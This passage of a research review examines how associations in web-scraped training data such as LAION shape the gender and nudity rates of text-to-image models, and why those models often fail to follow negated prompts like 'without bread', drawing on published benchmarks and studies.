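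The nearest published figure comes from ImageNet, an older dataset that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) ran a classifier for unsafe content over it, and the bikini category received an average score of 0.859 out of 1. Such a classifier may react to swimwear itself, so the score doesn't show how many of the pictures contain nudity. LAION's own detector confuses bikini pictures with explicit ones, according to *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (2024). Prabhu and Birhane also searched by hand and found about 60 objectionable pictures in five categories of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts. Some showed exposed private parts, but others showed people photographed on beaches without their consent. Prabhu and Birhane searched where they expected to find such pictures, so this count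 doesn't give a nudity rate either.

A direct count would be fairly simple. Researchers could draw one random sample of image-caption pairs with "beach" in the caption and another with "library", and have people record whether anyone pictured is nude, in swimwear or fully dressed. They should keep duplicates in the samples, because a model learns more from a picture that is repeated in its training data. Nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en consists of duplicates, according to a study that Birhane and colleagues cite. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides generated descriptions of people's appearance for that whole dataset, which might make a first estimate possible without new labels.

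The count should also cover the subset on which Stable Diffusion finished its training. After a first stage on all of LAION-2B-en, its developers continued with pictures that another program had rated as attractive. That program had learned from people's ratings of photographs and AI-generated images, and Buschek and Thorp report that a handful of users supplied most of the ratings in one of the collections it learned from. The last stage of training could have strengthened an association that is weak in LAION as a whole if these users preferred revealing pictures of women, or weakened it further if they preferred landscapes.

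### Evidence about newer models

LAION is direct evidence only about models trained on it, most of which date from 2022 and 2023. It can't show what current models from OpenAI or Google learned. Even in 2023, Birhane and colleagues wrote that little was known about the data behind DALL-E or Google's Imagen and Parti, though Schuhmann and colleagues report that Google trained the first Imagen on part of LAION-400M. Google has since replaced the Imagen line with its Gemini image models.

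Some of the findings probably apply beyond LAION, because any developer who collects captioned pictures from the web will get alt text from the same shops and search-engine specialists. Shopping sites were also among the most common sources in CommonPool, which offers some support for this. Hong and colleagues left "black" and "white" out of their analysis of identity words because captions with these words were usually about clothes.

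The strength of a particular association is much less likely to carry over, because a developer can buy licensed photographs, remove nudity or have a language model write new captions that mention what people are wearing. New captions could make a large difference in the beach example, because a phrase such as "in a long-sleeved shirt" would then appear with many of the pictures it describes. Outsiders can repeat the LAION audits for a newer model only if its developer publishes the training data or describes it in detail. Otherwise, they have to rely on the pictures the model generates, starting with its default rates.

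## How associations in the data reach the generated images

To find out how much of an association in the data a model has learned, researchers have to compare how often an attribute accompanies a word in the captions with how often it appears in images generated from that word. They have done this most thoroughly for gender, and the evidence for nudity is patchier.

### Gender in the captions and in the images

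Girrbach and colleagues set out to label every person in LAION-400M. They ran a detection program over the 376 million pictures still online and discarded people less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left about 200 million people. To label them, they had three multimodal language models judge the perceived gender of people in a sample, kept mainly the cases where all three agreed, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was correct on 97% of the pictures in its own test set and 90–95% of those in two other collections.

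The classifier labeled 42% of the people found in the pictures as men and 35% as women, and could not assign the rest to either group. Only 17% of the pictures showed men and women together. Because a caption describes the whole picture, most captions of people are paired with a single gender, which gives a model many chances to learn which words go with which gender.

The researchers then took 3,710 words for roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found every caption that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They also used each word to prompt Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, as in "A picture of a sailor". They planned 100 images per word from each model, or 742,000 in total. An image counted only if it showed exactly one person of recognisable gender, and the researchers stopped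 after 500 attempts at a word. They excluded words with fewer than 100 captions from the comparison.

The two shares had a correlation of 0.80 for both models, with an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues measured how much closer a word lay to photographs of women than to photographs of men. R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which photographs they used, and was highest with photographs from LAION.

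R² is the proportion of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for. Here, the share of women in the generated images varies widely from word to word, and the share of women in the captioned pictures accounts for about 64% of that variation. Predictions from the line are still rough, with a typical error 60% as large as that from guessing the overall average for every word.

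R² doesn't measure whether the model exaggerates. Suppose a model doubled every imbalance, so that 40% women in the data became 30% in the images and 55% became 60%. All the words would lie exactly on a line, so R² would be 1.

The Stable Diffusion comparison doesn't establish the cause either. The model's text encoder came from OpenAI, which trained it on a private collection of captioned pictures from the web. If sailors are mostly men in that collection too, the encoder could have contributed to the result. The comparison also used LAION-400M, whereas Stable Diffusion trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, though Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to be similar in this respect. The CLIP results don't have these problems, because those models trained on the dataset the researchers labelled.

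To explain the remaining third of the variation, Girrbach and colleagues suggest that other words in the captions matter, that the relationship may not be a straight line, and that the models may amplify some imbalances. Some of that third is probably measurement error. If a model draws women half the time, a sample of 100 images will typically be off by about five percentage points, and the classifier also makes mistakes. The unexplained third therefore doesn't measure how much bias the models added.

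The study measured gender, not nudity or clothing. Its findings make it more plausible that a model trained on revealing beach photographs will generate revealing beach images, because both effects would depend on what appears with a word in the training data. But nobody has made the same comparison for bare skin, and filters that remove sexual pictures could weaken the link for bare skin while leaving the link for gender intact.

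### Whether models exaggerate the data

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that image generators make stereotypes worse. They had Stable Diffusion generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared the results with US labour statistics. All the generated flight attendants were women, compared with a slight majority in the statistics, and 99% of the generated software developers were White, compared with 56% in the United States. The researchers used CLIP to classify the faces, so CLIP's own associations may have affected these figures.

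This comparison shows how much the images differ from American workplaces, but not whether the data or the model causes the difference. If photographs of flight attendants on the web nearly always show women, a model could match the proportions in its data and still produce these results.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used the training data as the baseline instead. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in 500 captioned LAION pictures with the share in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They calculated amplification as

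amplification = |women's share in generated images − 50| − |women's share in training images − 50|

with both shares in per cent. If women make up 25% of the engineers in the data and 10% of those in the generated images, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. A positive number means that the model has moved further from an even split. They left out occupations in which the data leaned towards one gender and the images towards the other.

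The average of 12.57 points overstates the amplification, because the prompts differed from the captions. Prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" never mentioned gender, whereas almost 60% of the captions did. People also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions described 68% of the female mechanics explicitly as women, but only 30% of the male mechanics as men. Women therefore make up a smaller share of the mechanics in pictures whose captions leave gender out than in the full set. Those pictures are the closer match for prompts that also leave it out.

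Some words also had different meanings in the captions and in the images. Captions with "president" included the heads of companies, business associations and a basketball team's operations. Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues tried several ways of making the comparison fairer:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
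| Random captions that name the occupation | Four standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | Four standard prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | Four standard prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | Four standard prompts | 4.35 |
| Random captions that name the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions named the person's gender, which left the model little to fill in. Among captions that didn't name it, amplification was 2.05 points. The model therefore stayed close to its data when the researchers used comparable captions, though some amplification remained.

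The results do not contradict those of Bianchi and colleagues, since a model can reproduce its data and still exaggerate the imbalances in society. The training data are the right baseline for deciding whether the model learned an association.

Small changes in wording affected the gender of the people in the images. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. A default rate measured with one prompt can therefore be badly wrong for another prompt about the same occupation.

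The same problem could distort a count of nudity in beach photographs. People who post nude pictures may mention the nudity in the caption, just as people point out when a mechanic is a woman. If they do, nudity will be less common in beach photographs whose captions don't mention it than in beach photographs overall. To predict how often the prompt "a woman reading on a beach" produces nudity, researchers should count nudity in pictures whose captions resemble the prompt and don't mention clothing or nudity.

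### Nudity that the prompt did not mention

Schramowski and colleagues made the closest comparison between nudity in the data and nudity in the output. They searched LAION-2B-en for "japanese body" and the equivalent phrases for 49 other countries. Japan had the highest share of explicit nudity among the 100 nearest images, about four times the average. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100 images from each phrase and a classifier to detect exposed genitals. Japan again had the highest share, at over 75%, compared with an average of 35%.

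| | Japan | Average of 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 100 pictures in the data | about 90% | 22% |
| 100 generated images | over 75% | 35% |

The match suggests that the model learned the association, but subtracting one row from the other wouldn't measure how much the model amplified it. CLIP retrieved the nearest pictures regardless of their captions, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, so an association between "Japanese" and nudity in CLIP could have affected both rows. The results also depend on the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues chose the ambiguous word "body" to expose the model's biases, and "a Japanese woman reading" would probably produce far less nudity.

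Changing the training data is a better test of cause. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed much of the sexual material before training, and when Schramowski and colleagues repeated the country test on that model, the average rate of nudity fell to 12%. One would expect this drop if the training pictures were largely responsible. But the new model also had a different text encoder, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the encoder.

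The same researchers built a larger set of prompts called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"). They searched Lexica, a website of pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 words and phrases describing sexual content, violence and other unpleasant subjects. They collected the prompts behind those pictures and removed duplicates, which left 4,703. Stable Diffusion then generated ten new images from each prompt, and two classifiers checked the images.

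The classifiers flagged 39% of the images. The rate varied with the search topic used to find the prompts, from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. It was 35% for sexual content, though this includes images flagged for other reasons, such as violence. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that one overcautious classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of images, which would put the true overall rate closer to 30%.

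Most of the prompts contained no offensive language. A tool for detecting toxic comments flagged only 1.5% of them, and a prompt's toxicity score correlated only weakly (0.22) with how often it produced inappropriate images. Blocking offensive words would therefore have missed most of the problem. However, some prompts described unpleasant scenes in inoffensive language, such as an armed robbery from the point of view of a shop's cat. Others, such as "veins on an arm forming a rose", did not mention anything inappropriate.

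The rates for I2P are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers found the prompts by searching for inappropriate pictures. I2P does show that inoffensive wording can produce such pictures repeatedly, and it provides a fixed test for comparing models.

### Sexual associations in CLIP

CLIP might pass on its own associations, separate from those the image generator learned. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine versions of CLIP with photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives. They used 20 pictures of women and 20 of men for each profession, excluding sexually suggestive ones. They then calculated how much closer CLIP placed each photograph to phrases such as "person to kiss" than to job titles such as "chemist".

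The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages for women and men, divided by the spread across all the photographs. A d of 0.8 counts as large. Photographs of women were significantly closer to the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, than photographs of men in eight of the nine versions for executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. The largest effect was 1.20.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 used the text encoder from one of the CLIP versions tested. In that version, d was 1.11 for doctors and 0.68 for executives, but almost zero for scientists. A high d could result from CLIP placing women close to sexual phrases or from it placing men closer to the job titles. The test suggests how prompts for "a doctor" and "a female doctor" might differ in the encoder, but it doesn't predict how often either would produce a sexualized image.

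In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used photographs of ten White women, each with several facial expressions. The women wore a black shirt in half the pictures and only a bra on top in the other half. A captioning program based on CLIP wrote 1,000 captions for each picture. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she wore only the bra. Clothing therefore changed how the program described the same woman with the same expression. This is indirect evidence about image generation, which turns words into pictures.

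Wolfe and colleagues also found that two image generators produced sexualized images more often for girls than for boys when prompts gave a young person's age.

### The Lensa portraits

Lensa, an app that turned selfies into artistic portraits, shows what such associations might look like to a customer. Melissa Heikkilä wrote in MIT Technology Review (2022) that 16 of her 100 portraits were topless and another 14 showed her in very little clothing and sexualized poses. Her colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors. Heikkilä is Asian, and many of her images showed what she called generic Asian women, apparently modelled on anime and video games. When she told the app that she was male, the portraits showed her clothed.

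The app ran on Stable Diffusion, so the LAION data are a plausible source. But Lensa supplied the prompts, and Heikkilä thought the male setting probably used different ones. If the prompts specified a warrior for the male setting and a goddess for the female one, some of the difference came from the operator's instructions. Prisma Labs, which makes Lensa, said that "sporadic sexualization" affected all genders.

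Her longer article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me—without my consent* (2022), adds that Lensa apparently did not use Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter. If so, customers would have seen images that other services withheld. One customer's portraits can't show how often the app produced such images, and her account doesn't suggest that anyone had told the model to keep her clothed.

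### Newer models and human preferences

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can be used to test whether cleaner data solved the problem. Its training data are secret, but its developers describe filtering out sexual content, removing duplicates and using a model to write new captions. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 13,200 images with this model and another 13,200 with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts asked for a "front photo" of a man or woman of a given race, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "unintelligent".

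In both models' images, women were shown with bare necks, shoulders and cleavage more often than men, whatever the adjective. A classifier also flagged more of the images of women as sexual. The researchers noticed the difference in clothing by looking through the images and did not measure the area of visible skin. Low necklines are common in ordinary women's clothing, so more visible skin does not necessarily mean sexualization. The results suggest that a gender difference remained despite the newer model's filtering, but not that this model often produces nudity.

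*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found a different pattern when people rated the images. Pictures of women from neutral prompts received significantly lower ratings for sexual or otherwise unsafe content than pictures of men from either positive or negative prompts. Negative descriptions raised the ratings for both women and men. The findings may conflict because classifiers and people judge the same neckline differently. The studies also used different prompts, so a fair test would have people and a classifier rate the same images.

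Training on human preferences could add sexualization that the original captions didn't cause. Developers use reward models, programs that score images for quality or appeal, to choose among finished images and to train generators further. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of optimizing images for higher scores. They left the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusted its random starting noise to raise the image's score.

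The prompts described everyday scenes, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimizing for PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of people using a public web app, raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In some images of women, clothing disappeared as the score improved. Visible skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

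PickScore had the strongest effect of the reward models tested, and the researchers set the classifier's threshold low enough to count even mildly suggestive images. They also adjusted the noise rather than training a generator on the scores, which could give different results. Still, the experiment shows that a system can add sexual content to the image for an innocent prompt because a reward model gives such content higher scores. An audit of captions and pictures would miss this source, so the developer would also have to check which images people chose when rating them and what the reward model learned from those choices.

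The generators in these tests are open models, mostly small or fast versions. The tests don't cover the current image models from OpenAI or Google, whose default rates may be much lower. Tests of those products would reflect their rewriting steps and output filters as well as the image model.

### Defaults and instructions

Nearly all these experiments used prompts that left the measured attribute open. "A picture of a sailor" doesn't specify gender, and "japanese body" neither requests nor excludes nudity. The results are therefore default rates. They show that models learned associations from their data or later training, but the images did not break any constraint.

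An added instruction is more likely to fail when the default rate is high. If an instruction divided the odds of nudity by ten, as in the invented beach example, nudity would still appear in 23% of the images at a default rate of 75%, compared with about 5% at a default rate of 35%. A real instruction may not have that much effect.

Seshadri and colleagues have some evidence that naming a person's gender in the prompt can determine the gender shown in the image. When they prompted Stable Diffusion with LAION captions that named the person's gender, 98.4% of the generated images matched the gender in the original photograph. The model therefore usually drew a woman when the prompt asked for one, even though its defaults for many occupations were heavily male. However, an average across occupations can hide a higher failure rate for the most imbalanced ones. These prompts also named what should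 appear, which may be easier for a model than leaving something out.

Bianchi and colleagues found cases in which explicit wording in a prompt did not override the model's associations. When asked for "a white poor person", Stable Diffusion generated mostly people with darker skin, much as it did for "a poor person". A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple or dilapidated house. In DALL·E, "a disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a disabled woman who seemed to be listening to someone else, but the problem disappeared when "blonde" replaced "disabled".

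These cases look more like overrides, because the images followed the stereotype instead of what the prompts specified. But Bianchi and colleagues selected striking examples and did not report failure rates for them. They also concluded that the model was "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness. If that is literally true, the model lacked the ability to meet the request, so the failure was not an override. But most of the images failed, not all of them, so the model may sometimes have succeeded.

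A better test would be to generate many images from each of the prompts "a white poor person", "a white person" and "a poor person", and compare how often they show a White person. If "a white person" usually produced a White person but "a white poor person" often didn't, the association with poverty would be a likely cause. If "a white person" often failed to produce one too, the model may not have treated "white" as a description of the person, since the word usually describes clothes in web captions.

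## Whether the model registers the word "no"

If the word "without" has no effect on the generator, "a bakery without bread" works like a request for a bakery and bread. The bread in the picture may then come from the prompt rather than from a learned association between bakeries and bread. Whenever a prompt names the thing it excludes, it is therefore doubtful that the model registered the constraint, which is the third premise of the argument for an override.

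### Captions rarely mention what is absent

Captions usually describe what a picture shows. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation in 2.91 million of LAION-400M's 414 million captions, or 0.70%. Even these captions often negate something unrelated to the picture. One caption for a recipe reads "You will NOT fail with this technique", and another is about how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

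Such captions give a model plenty of evidence that "glasses" goes with pictures of glasses, but little that "without glasses" goes with bare faces. Suppose, in an invented example, that the word "glasses" in a caption multiplies the odds of glasses in the picture by 50, and that putting "without" in front of it divides them by 5. For a generator that has learned these captions perfectly, the odds of glasses are then ten times as high with the prompt "a man without glasses" as with one that never mentions glasses, because "without" only partly offsets the effect of naming them.

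CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses, has trouble with even simple negations. Park, Lee and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces, each paired with two descriptions, for example that the person wore glasses and that the person did not. Across 40 attributes, CLIP chose the right description 60.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How CLIP encodes a negated caption

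*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger set of tests called NegBench. In one of them, CLIP scores four descriptions of a picture, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. For a picture of a dog, the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one might be "This image does not include a dog".

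On one standard collection of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when it was affirmative and 3% when it was negated. Random guessing would give 25%, so something must have pushed CLIP towards the wrong answers. If "not" barely changes the score, a picture of a dog will match "not a dog" better than "not a cat", even though "not a dog" is false. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the models they tested often chose descriptions that wrongly negated an object in the picture.

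They also compared the numbers CLIP produces for affirmative and negated captions about the same object, using 24 wordings of each kind. The two groups overlapped. An encoder trained only on text separated them, so numbers of this sort can represent negation. CLIP's training on web captions apparently did little to make it learn the difference.

Larger versions of CLIP did no better, but training on different captions helped. Alhamoud and colleagues had a language model suggest objects that would fit a picture, used a detection program to confirm that they were absent, and then had the language model write captions that mentioned their absence. Further training on about 30 million of these captions raised CLIP's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about another collection of pictures from 39.2% to 47.3%, whereas using the training pictures' original captions lowered it to 34.7%. Adding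 multiple-choice questions to the training on new captions raised accuracy to 54.4%, but also made the training more like the test.

Models that answer questions about pictures may improve more with size. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that they struggled significantly with negation, but also that performance gets worse and then better as models grow.

### The unwanted object in the padding

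In older versions of Stable Diffusion, the name of an unwanted object is hard to remove even by editing the encoded prompt. CLIP's text encoder always produces 77 sets of numbers, one for each position in a fixed-length text. A short prompt such as "a man without glasses" fills only a few positions, and end-of-text markers fill the rest. The numbers at each position also reflect the words before it, so the numbers for these markers can carry the content of the prompt, including "glasses".

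Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, tested this by setting parts of the encoded prompt to zero. When they erased only the numbers for "glasses" or only those for the padding, the man in the picture still wore glasses. The glasses disappeared only when they erased both, which often changed other parts of the picture too. In a related test, they replaced the numbers for every word of a prompt with copies of the numbers from a single padding position, and the pictures still had similar content.

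These experiments show where the encoded prompt stores "glasses", but not what happened to "without", because Li and colleagues did not erase that word separately. The finding also may not apply to newer models. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the padding was to the encoded words, and the average was 0.40 in older models and 0.02 in newer ones built on transformers. Yet they found that newer models also often put bread in "a bakery without bread", so padding can't be the whole explanation.

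### How often generators leave out what a prompt excludes

CLIP's mistakes are only indirect evidence about pictures. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested image generators directly with a benchmark called T2I-NSI. It consists of pairs of prompts, one that asks for something and one that excludes it, such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". Three programs estimate how clearly the lamp appears in each picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and the benchmark takes the middle estimate. Its measure of sensitivity is

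sensitivity = score for the lamp with the positive prompt − score for the lamp with the negated prompt

A perfect model would score 1, and a model on which the negation had no effect would score about 0.

| Model | Pairs of prompts | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| FLUX.2 (klein, 9B) | 151,970 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 |
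| Midjourney v7 (only negations such as "no" and "not") | 228 | 0.027 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 151,970 | 0.020 |

These numbers exaggerate how badly the models did, so a sensitivity of 0.04 doesn't mean that the model obeys 4% of negations. The programs gave an object an average score of only about 0.64 when the prompt asked for it, so even removing it completely would have produced a sensitivity of about 0.64 rather than 1. Two of the three programs also gave nearly the same scores to both pictures in a pair. Because the benchmark uses the middle estimate, a change that only the third program detects has a limited effect on the result.

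Nine raters, who did not see the prompts, judged images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image for a representative sample of 300 prompt pairs per model. They saw the excluded thing in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts. By their ratings, the models drew the thing when asked and left it out when told to in only 6.2% of pairs. The automatic metric put this figure at 0.5%.

The metric classified a pair the same way as the raters only 42% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. The raters didn't agree closely with each other either. The metric's categories are therefore unreliable for individual pairs, and its ranking of the models deserves some caution. But most negations failed in the two open models according to both the raters and the metric.

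The open models averaged 0.027 when Gautam and colleagues ran them on the 1,200 prompt pairs used for GPT-Image-1.5, so easier prompts do not explain the commercial models' lead. Part of the lead could come from a language model that rewrites "a desk without a lamp" as a description of a bare desk before the image model receives it. The raters did not examine the commercial models' images, so there is no equivalent of the 87.3% figure for them. The benchmark does not cover the newer image models that OpenAI and Google have since released.

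### When the prompt excludes a color

The prompt "a desk without a lamp" excludes an object. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can exclude a property while keeping the object, as in "a photo of a non-red cup". Its 4,800 prompts cover colors, materials and relations such as "the backpack is not above the parking meter". An image passes only if every object in the prompt appears, so a model can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

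In a test of eleven configurations of open models, which produced 211,200 images, nine configurations did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on prompts with one positive statement. FLUX.2-klein had the largest drop, from 72.8% to 29.0%. Janus-Pro's score barely changed (55.2% to 54.8%) and was the highest on negated statements.

The effect of negation depended on what the prompt excluded. Average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for color, but only from 45.8% to 43.2% for "near" and "far from". Of all the failed statements in the benchmark, both positive and negated, 41.5% were negated statements where the picture showed what the prompt had excluded. Most of the other failures involved missing objects, extra objects or unfulfilled positive requests.

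This benchmark's automatic scoring is more trustworthy than that of T2I-NSI. On 600 images, its scores agreed with the majority of three human raters with a kappa of 0.72, while the average kappa between a single rater and the other two was 0.66. The researchers used 140 of these images to tune the scoring, so the agreement on new images may be somewhat lower.

The color results suggest that naming a color can make it more likely to appear. When a prompt requested a color, 85% of the images passed, so at most 15% failed because of missing or extra objects. If such errors were about as common with negated prompts, more than half of the images for prompts like "a non-red cup" showed the excluded color, or one the scoring program could not clearly distinguish from it. Cups come in many colors, so "a photo of a cup" would probably produce a red one much less often.

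That comparison is an estimate, because the benchmark has no prompt that leaves out the color, as Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that a model can pass a negated statement by chance, since a cup can be many colors other than red. Their benchmark can therefore show that the forbidden property is absent, but not that the negation caused this. T2I-NSI has the same gap, because it compares "without a lamp" with "with a lamp" but never with a prompt that doesn't mention a lamp, such as "a desk".

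### Why a better encoder may not be enough

If CLIP's text encoder is the problem, replacing it should help. Park, Lee and colleagues trained a version called NegationCLIP on 229,000 pictures whose captions correctly said that something was absent. They changed only the text encoder, so it could replace the original in existing image generators. They tested it by having it choose which of two descriptions fitted a picture, one saying that an object was present and the other that it was absent. Accuracy rose from 67% to 80% for the largest standard version.

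The improvement hardly carried over to the images in NegT2IBench. With NegationCLIP, Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the margin of error. On prompts with a single negated statement, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 44.3%.

One likely reason is that Stable Diffusion's image network was trained on the original encoder's output, where the difference between "red" and "not red" was faint and rarely matched a difference in the pictures. A new encoder can make the difference clear, but the image network was not trained to use it. CLIP's training also compares the picture with a single summary of the caption, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's output at every position. NegationCLIP may therefore have improved the summary more than the output that Stable Diffusion uses.

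However, Elfatairy and colleagues ran the original model at a guidance scale of 9.0 and the NegationCLIP version at 7.5, so the prompt influenced the original model's images more strongly. This could have hidden a benefit from the new encoder. Park, Lee and colleagues report that the same replacement did improve negation in generated images. According to Elfatairy and colleagues, that test used 107 prompts and a multimodal language model as the judge. Such judges can be unreliable on negation. In the validation of NegT2IBench, all eight judges' answers matched people's less closely when the question was "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?". The two NegationCLIP tests also used different prompts, so the encoder could help with absent objects and do little for colors.

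Qwen-Image is another reason to doubt that the encoder is the only problem. It encodes prompts with a full language model, trained on far more negation than CLIP. Its score still fell from 67.5% on one positive statement to 35.2% on one negated statement. Its encoder may preserve the meaning of "non-red" while its image network lacks the training to use it. In that case, the failure is a general weakness with negation, which would appear whether or not the scene is associated with the forbidden thing.

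### Whether associations make negation fail more often

Neither benchmark varied how strongly the forbidden thing was associated with the scene. Elfatairy and colleagues used a language model to choose properties that were plausible or at least possible to draw. One resulting prompt is "a photo of a non-brown orange", which an ordinary orange already satisfies. In T2I-NSI, one negated prompt begins "There is not an ambulance on the road", where the road is a rural highway. All three open models drew an ambulance, according to the metric. Few photographs of country roads contain ambulances, so the word in the prompt is a likelier cause than the scene.

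Park, Singh and colleagues argue that models reliably remove bread from a room but often fail to remove it from a bakery, because bakeries and bread are so closely linked in the training data. They illustrate this with example images rather than failure rates. Li and colleagues measured a similar contrast by generating 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion and using a program to detect glasses. The detection score was 0.819 for the prompt "a man without glasses" and 0.122 for "a face without glasses".

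This contrast at least shows that naming glasses doesn't always produce them. Li and colleagues also noticed that "a man" alone often produced glasses, and that many training pictures of men with glasses had captions that didn't mention them. An association between men and glasses could therefore plausibly explain the difference. But Li and colleagues report no score for "a man" or "a face" alone, and without those default rates, the results fit several explanations.

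The table shows three possibilities for the bakery and the room. Each percentage is the share of pictures that contain bread, and the numbers are invented.

| Effect of adding "without bread" | "a bakery" | "a bakery without bread" | "a room" | "a room without bread" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Divides the odds of bread by ten | 95% | 66% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Multiplies the odds of bread by ten | 95% | 99.5% | 2% | 17% |

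The negated prompts alone would not distinguish the three cases, because all three would produce plenty of bread in the bakery and little in the room. In the first case, the negation had no effect. In the second, it worked equally well in both scenes, but much of the bread remained in the bakery because bakeries have a high default rate. Only the second case fits the definition of an override. In the third, bread appeared more often than if the user had not mentioned it.

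Comparing each negated prompt with the same prompt without the negation would distinguish these cases. The low scores in both benchmarks suggest that the first and third are common, at least in open models. If the prompt said "without bread" and the image shows a bakery with bread, the image is therefore weak evidence that an association overrode the instruction.

This objection applies much less to "fully clothed", which contains no negation and doesn't name nudity. If a model fails to follow the phrase, difficulty with the word "no" can't be the reason, although the phrase may be too rare or too vague in captions to have much effect.

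### Describing what should be there instead

If naming an unwanted thing makes a model more likely to draw it, "wearing a coat" should work better than "not nude", because it rules out most nudity without mentioning it. NegT2IBench tests this idea indirectly, since a user who wants a cup that isn't red can ask for a blue one. The models gave objects the requested color in 85.0% of images but avoided a forbidden color in only 31.3%. Asking for another color would therefore have met the constraint far more often, though the user would have to choose the color.

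Rewording a negated prompt as a positive one would help less where models also struggle with the positive version. In this benchmark, "not far from the bench" means the same as "near the bench", and average accuracy on positive and negated statements about distance differed by less than three percentage points.

Gautam and colleagues compared ways of expressing negation and found that all three open models were most sensitive to prompts that used a word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" instead of "clean". FLUX.2's sensitivity was 0.058 for these prompts and 0.027 for prompts with words such as "no" and "not". Qwen-Image's was 0.051 and 0.011. This agrees with the advice to describe what should be there, but the opposite-word prompts also include some like "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing", which still names the tiger, though two of the three models left it out.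 The two groups of prompts also exclude different things, so some of the gap may come from the subjects rather than the wording.

Park, Singh and colleagues found less support for Google's suggestion to ask for an "empty" street. They tested 480 prompts that expressed absence with six different words, and scored how well each image matched its prompt from 0 to 1, using a program that answers questions about images.

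| Word in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| no | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| empty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| missing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| nothing | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| nobody | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

"Empty" did worse than "no" in three of the four models, though the word itself doesn't name the unwanted object. However, the prompts for each word probably had different subjects. An empty cat bowl may be harder to draw than a street with nobody in it, because pictures of cat bowls often show food or water. The large gap between "no" and "without", which mean nearly the same, also suggests that the subjects strongly influenced the scores.

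Park, Singh and colleagues developed a method that uses positive descriptions. For "a shoe without laces", a language model writes one set of descriptions that avoid both laces and negation, such as "a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper", and another set that feature laces prominently. The method then shifts the encoded prompt towards what the first set has in common and away from what the second set shares. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.60 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.66 to 0.84 in FLUX.1. The gain could come from either shift, and a simpler test would be to use the slip-on shoe description as the prompt.

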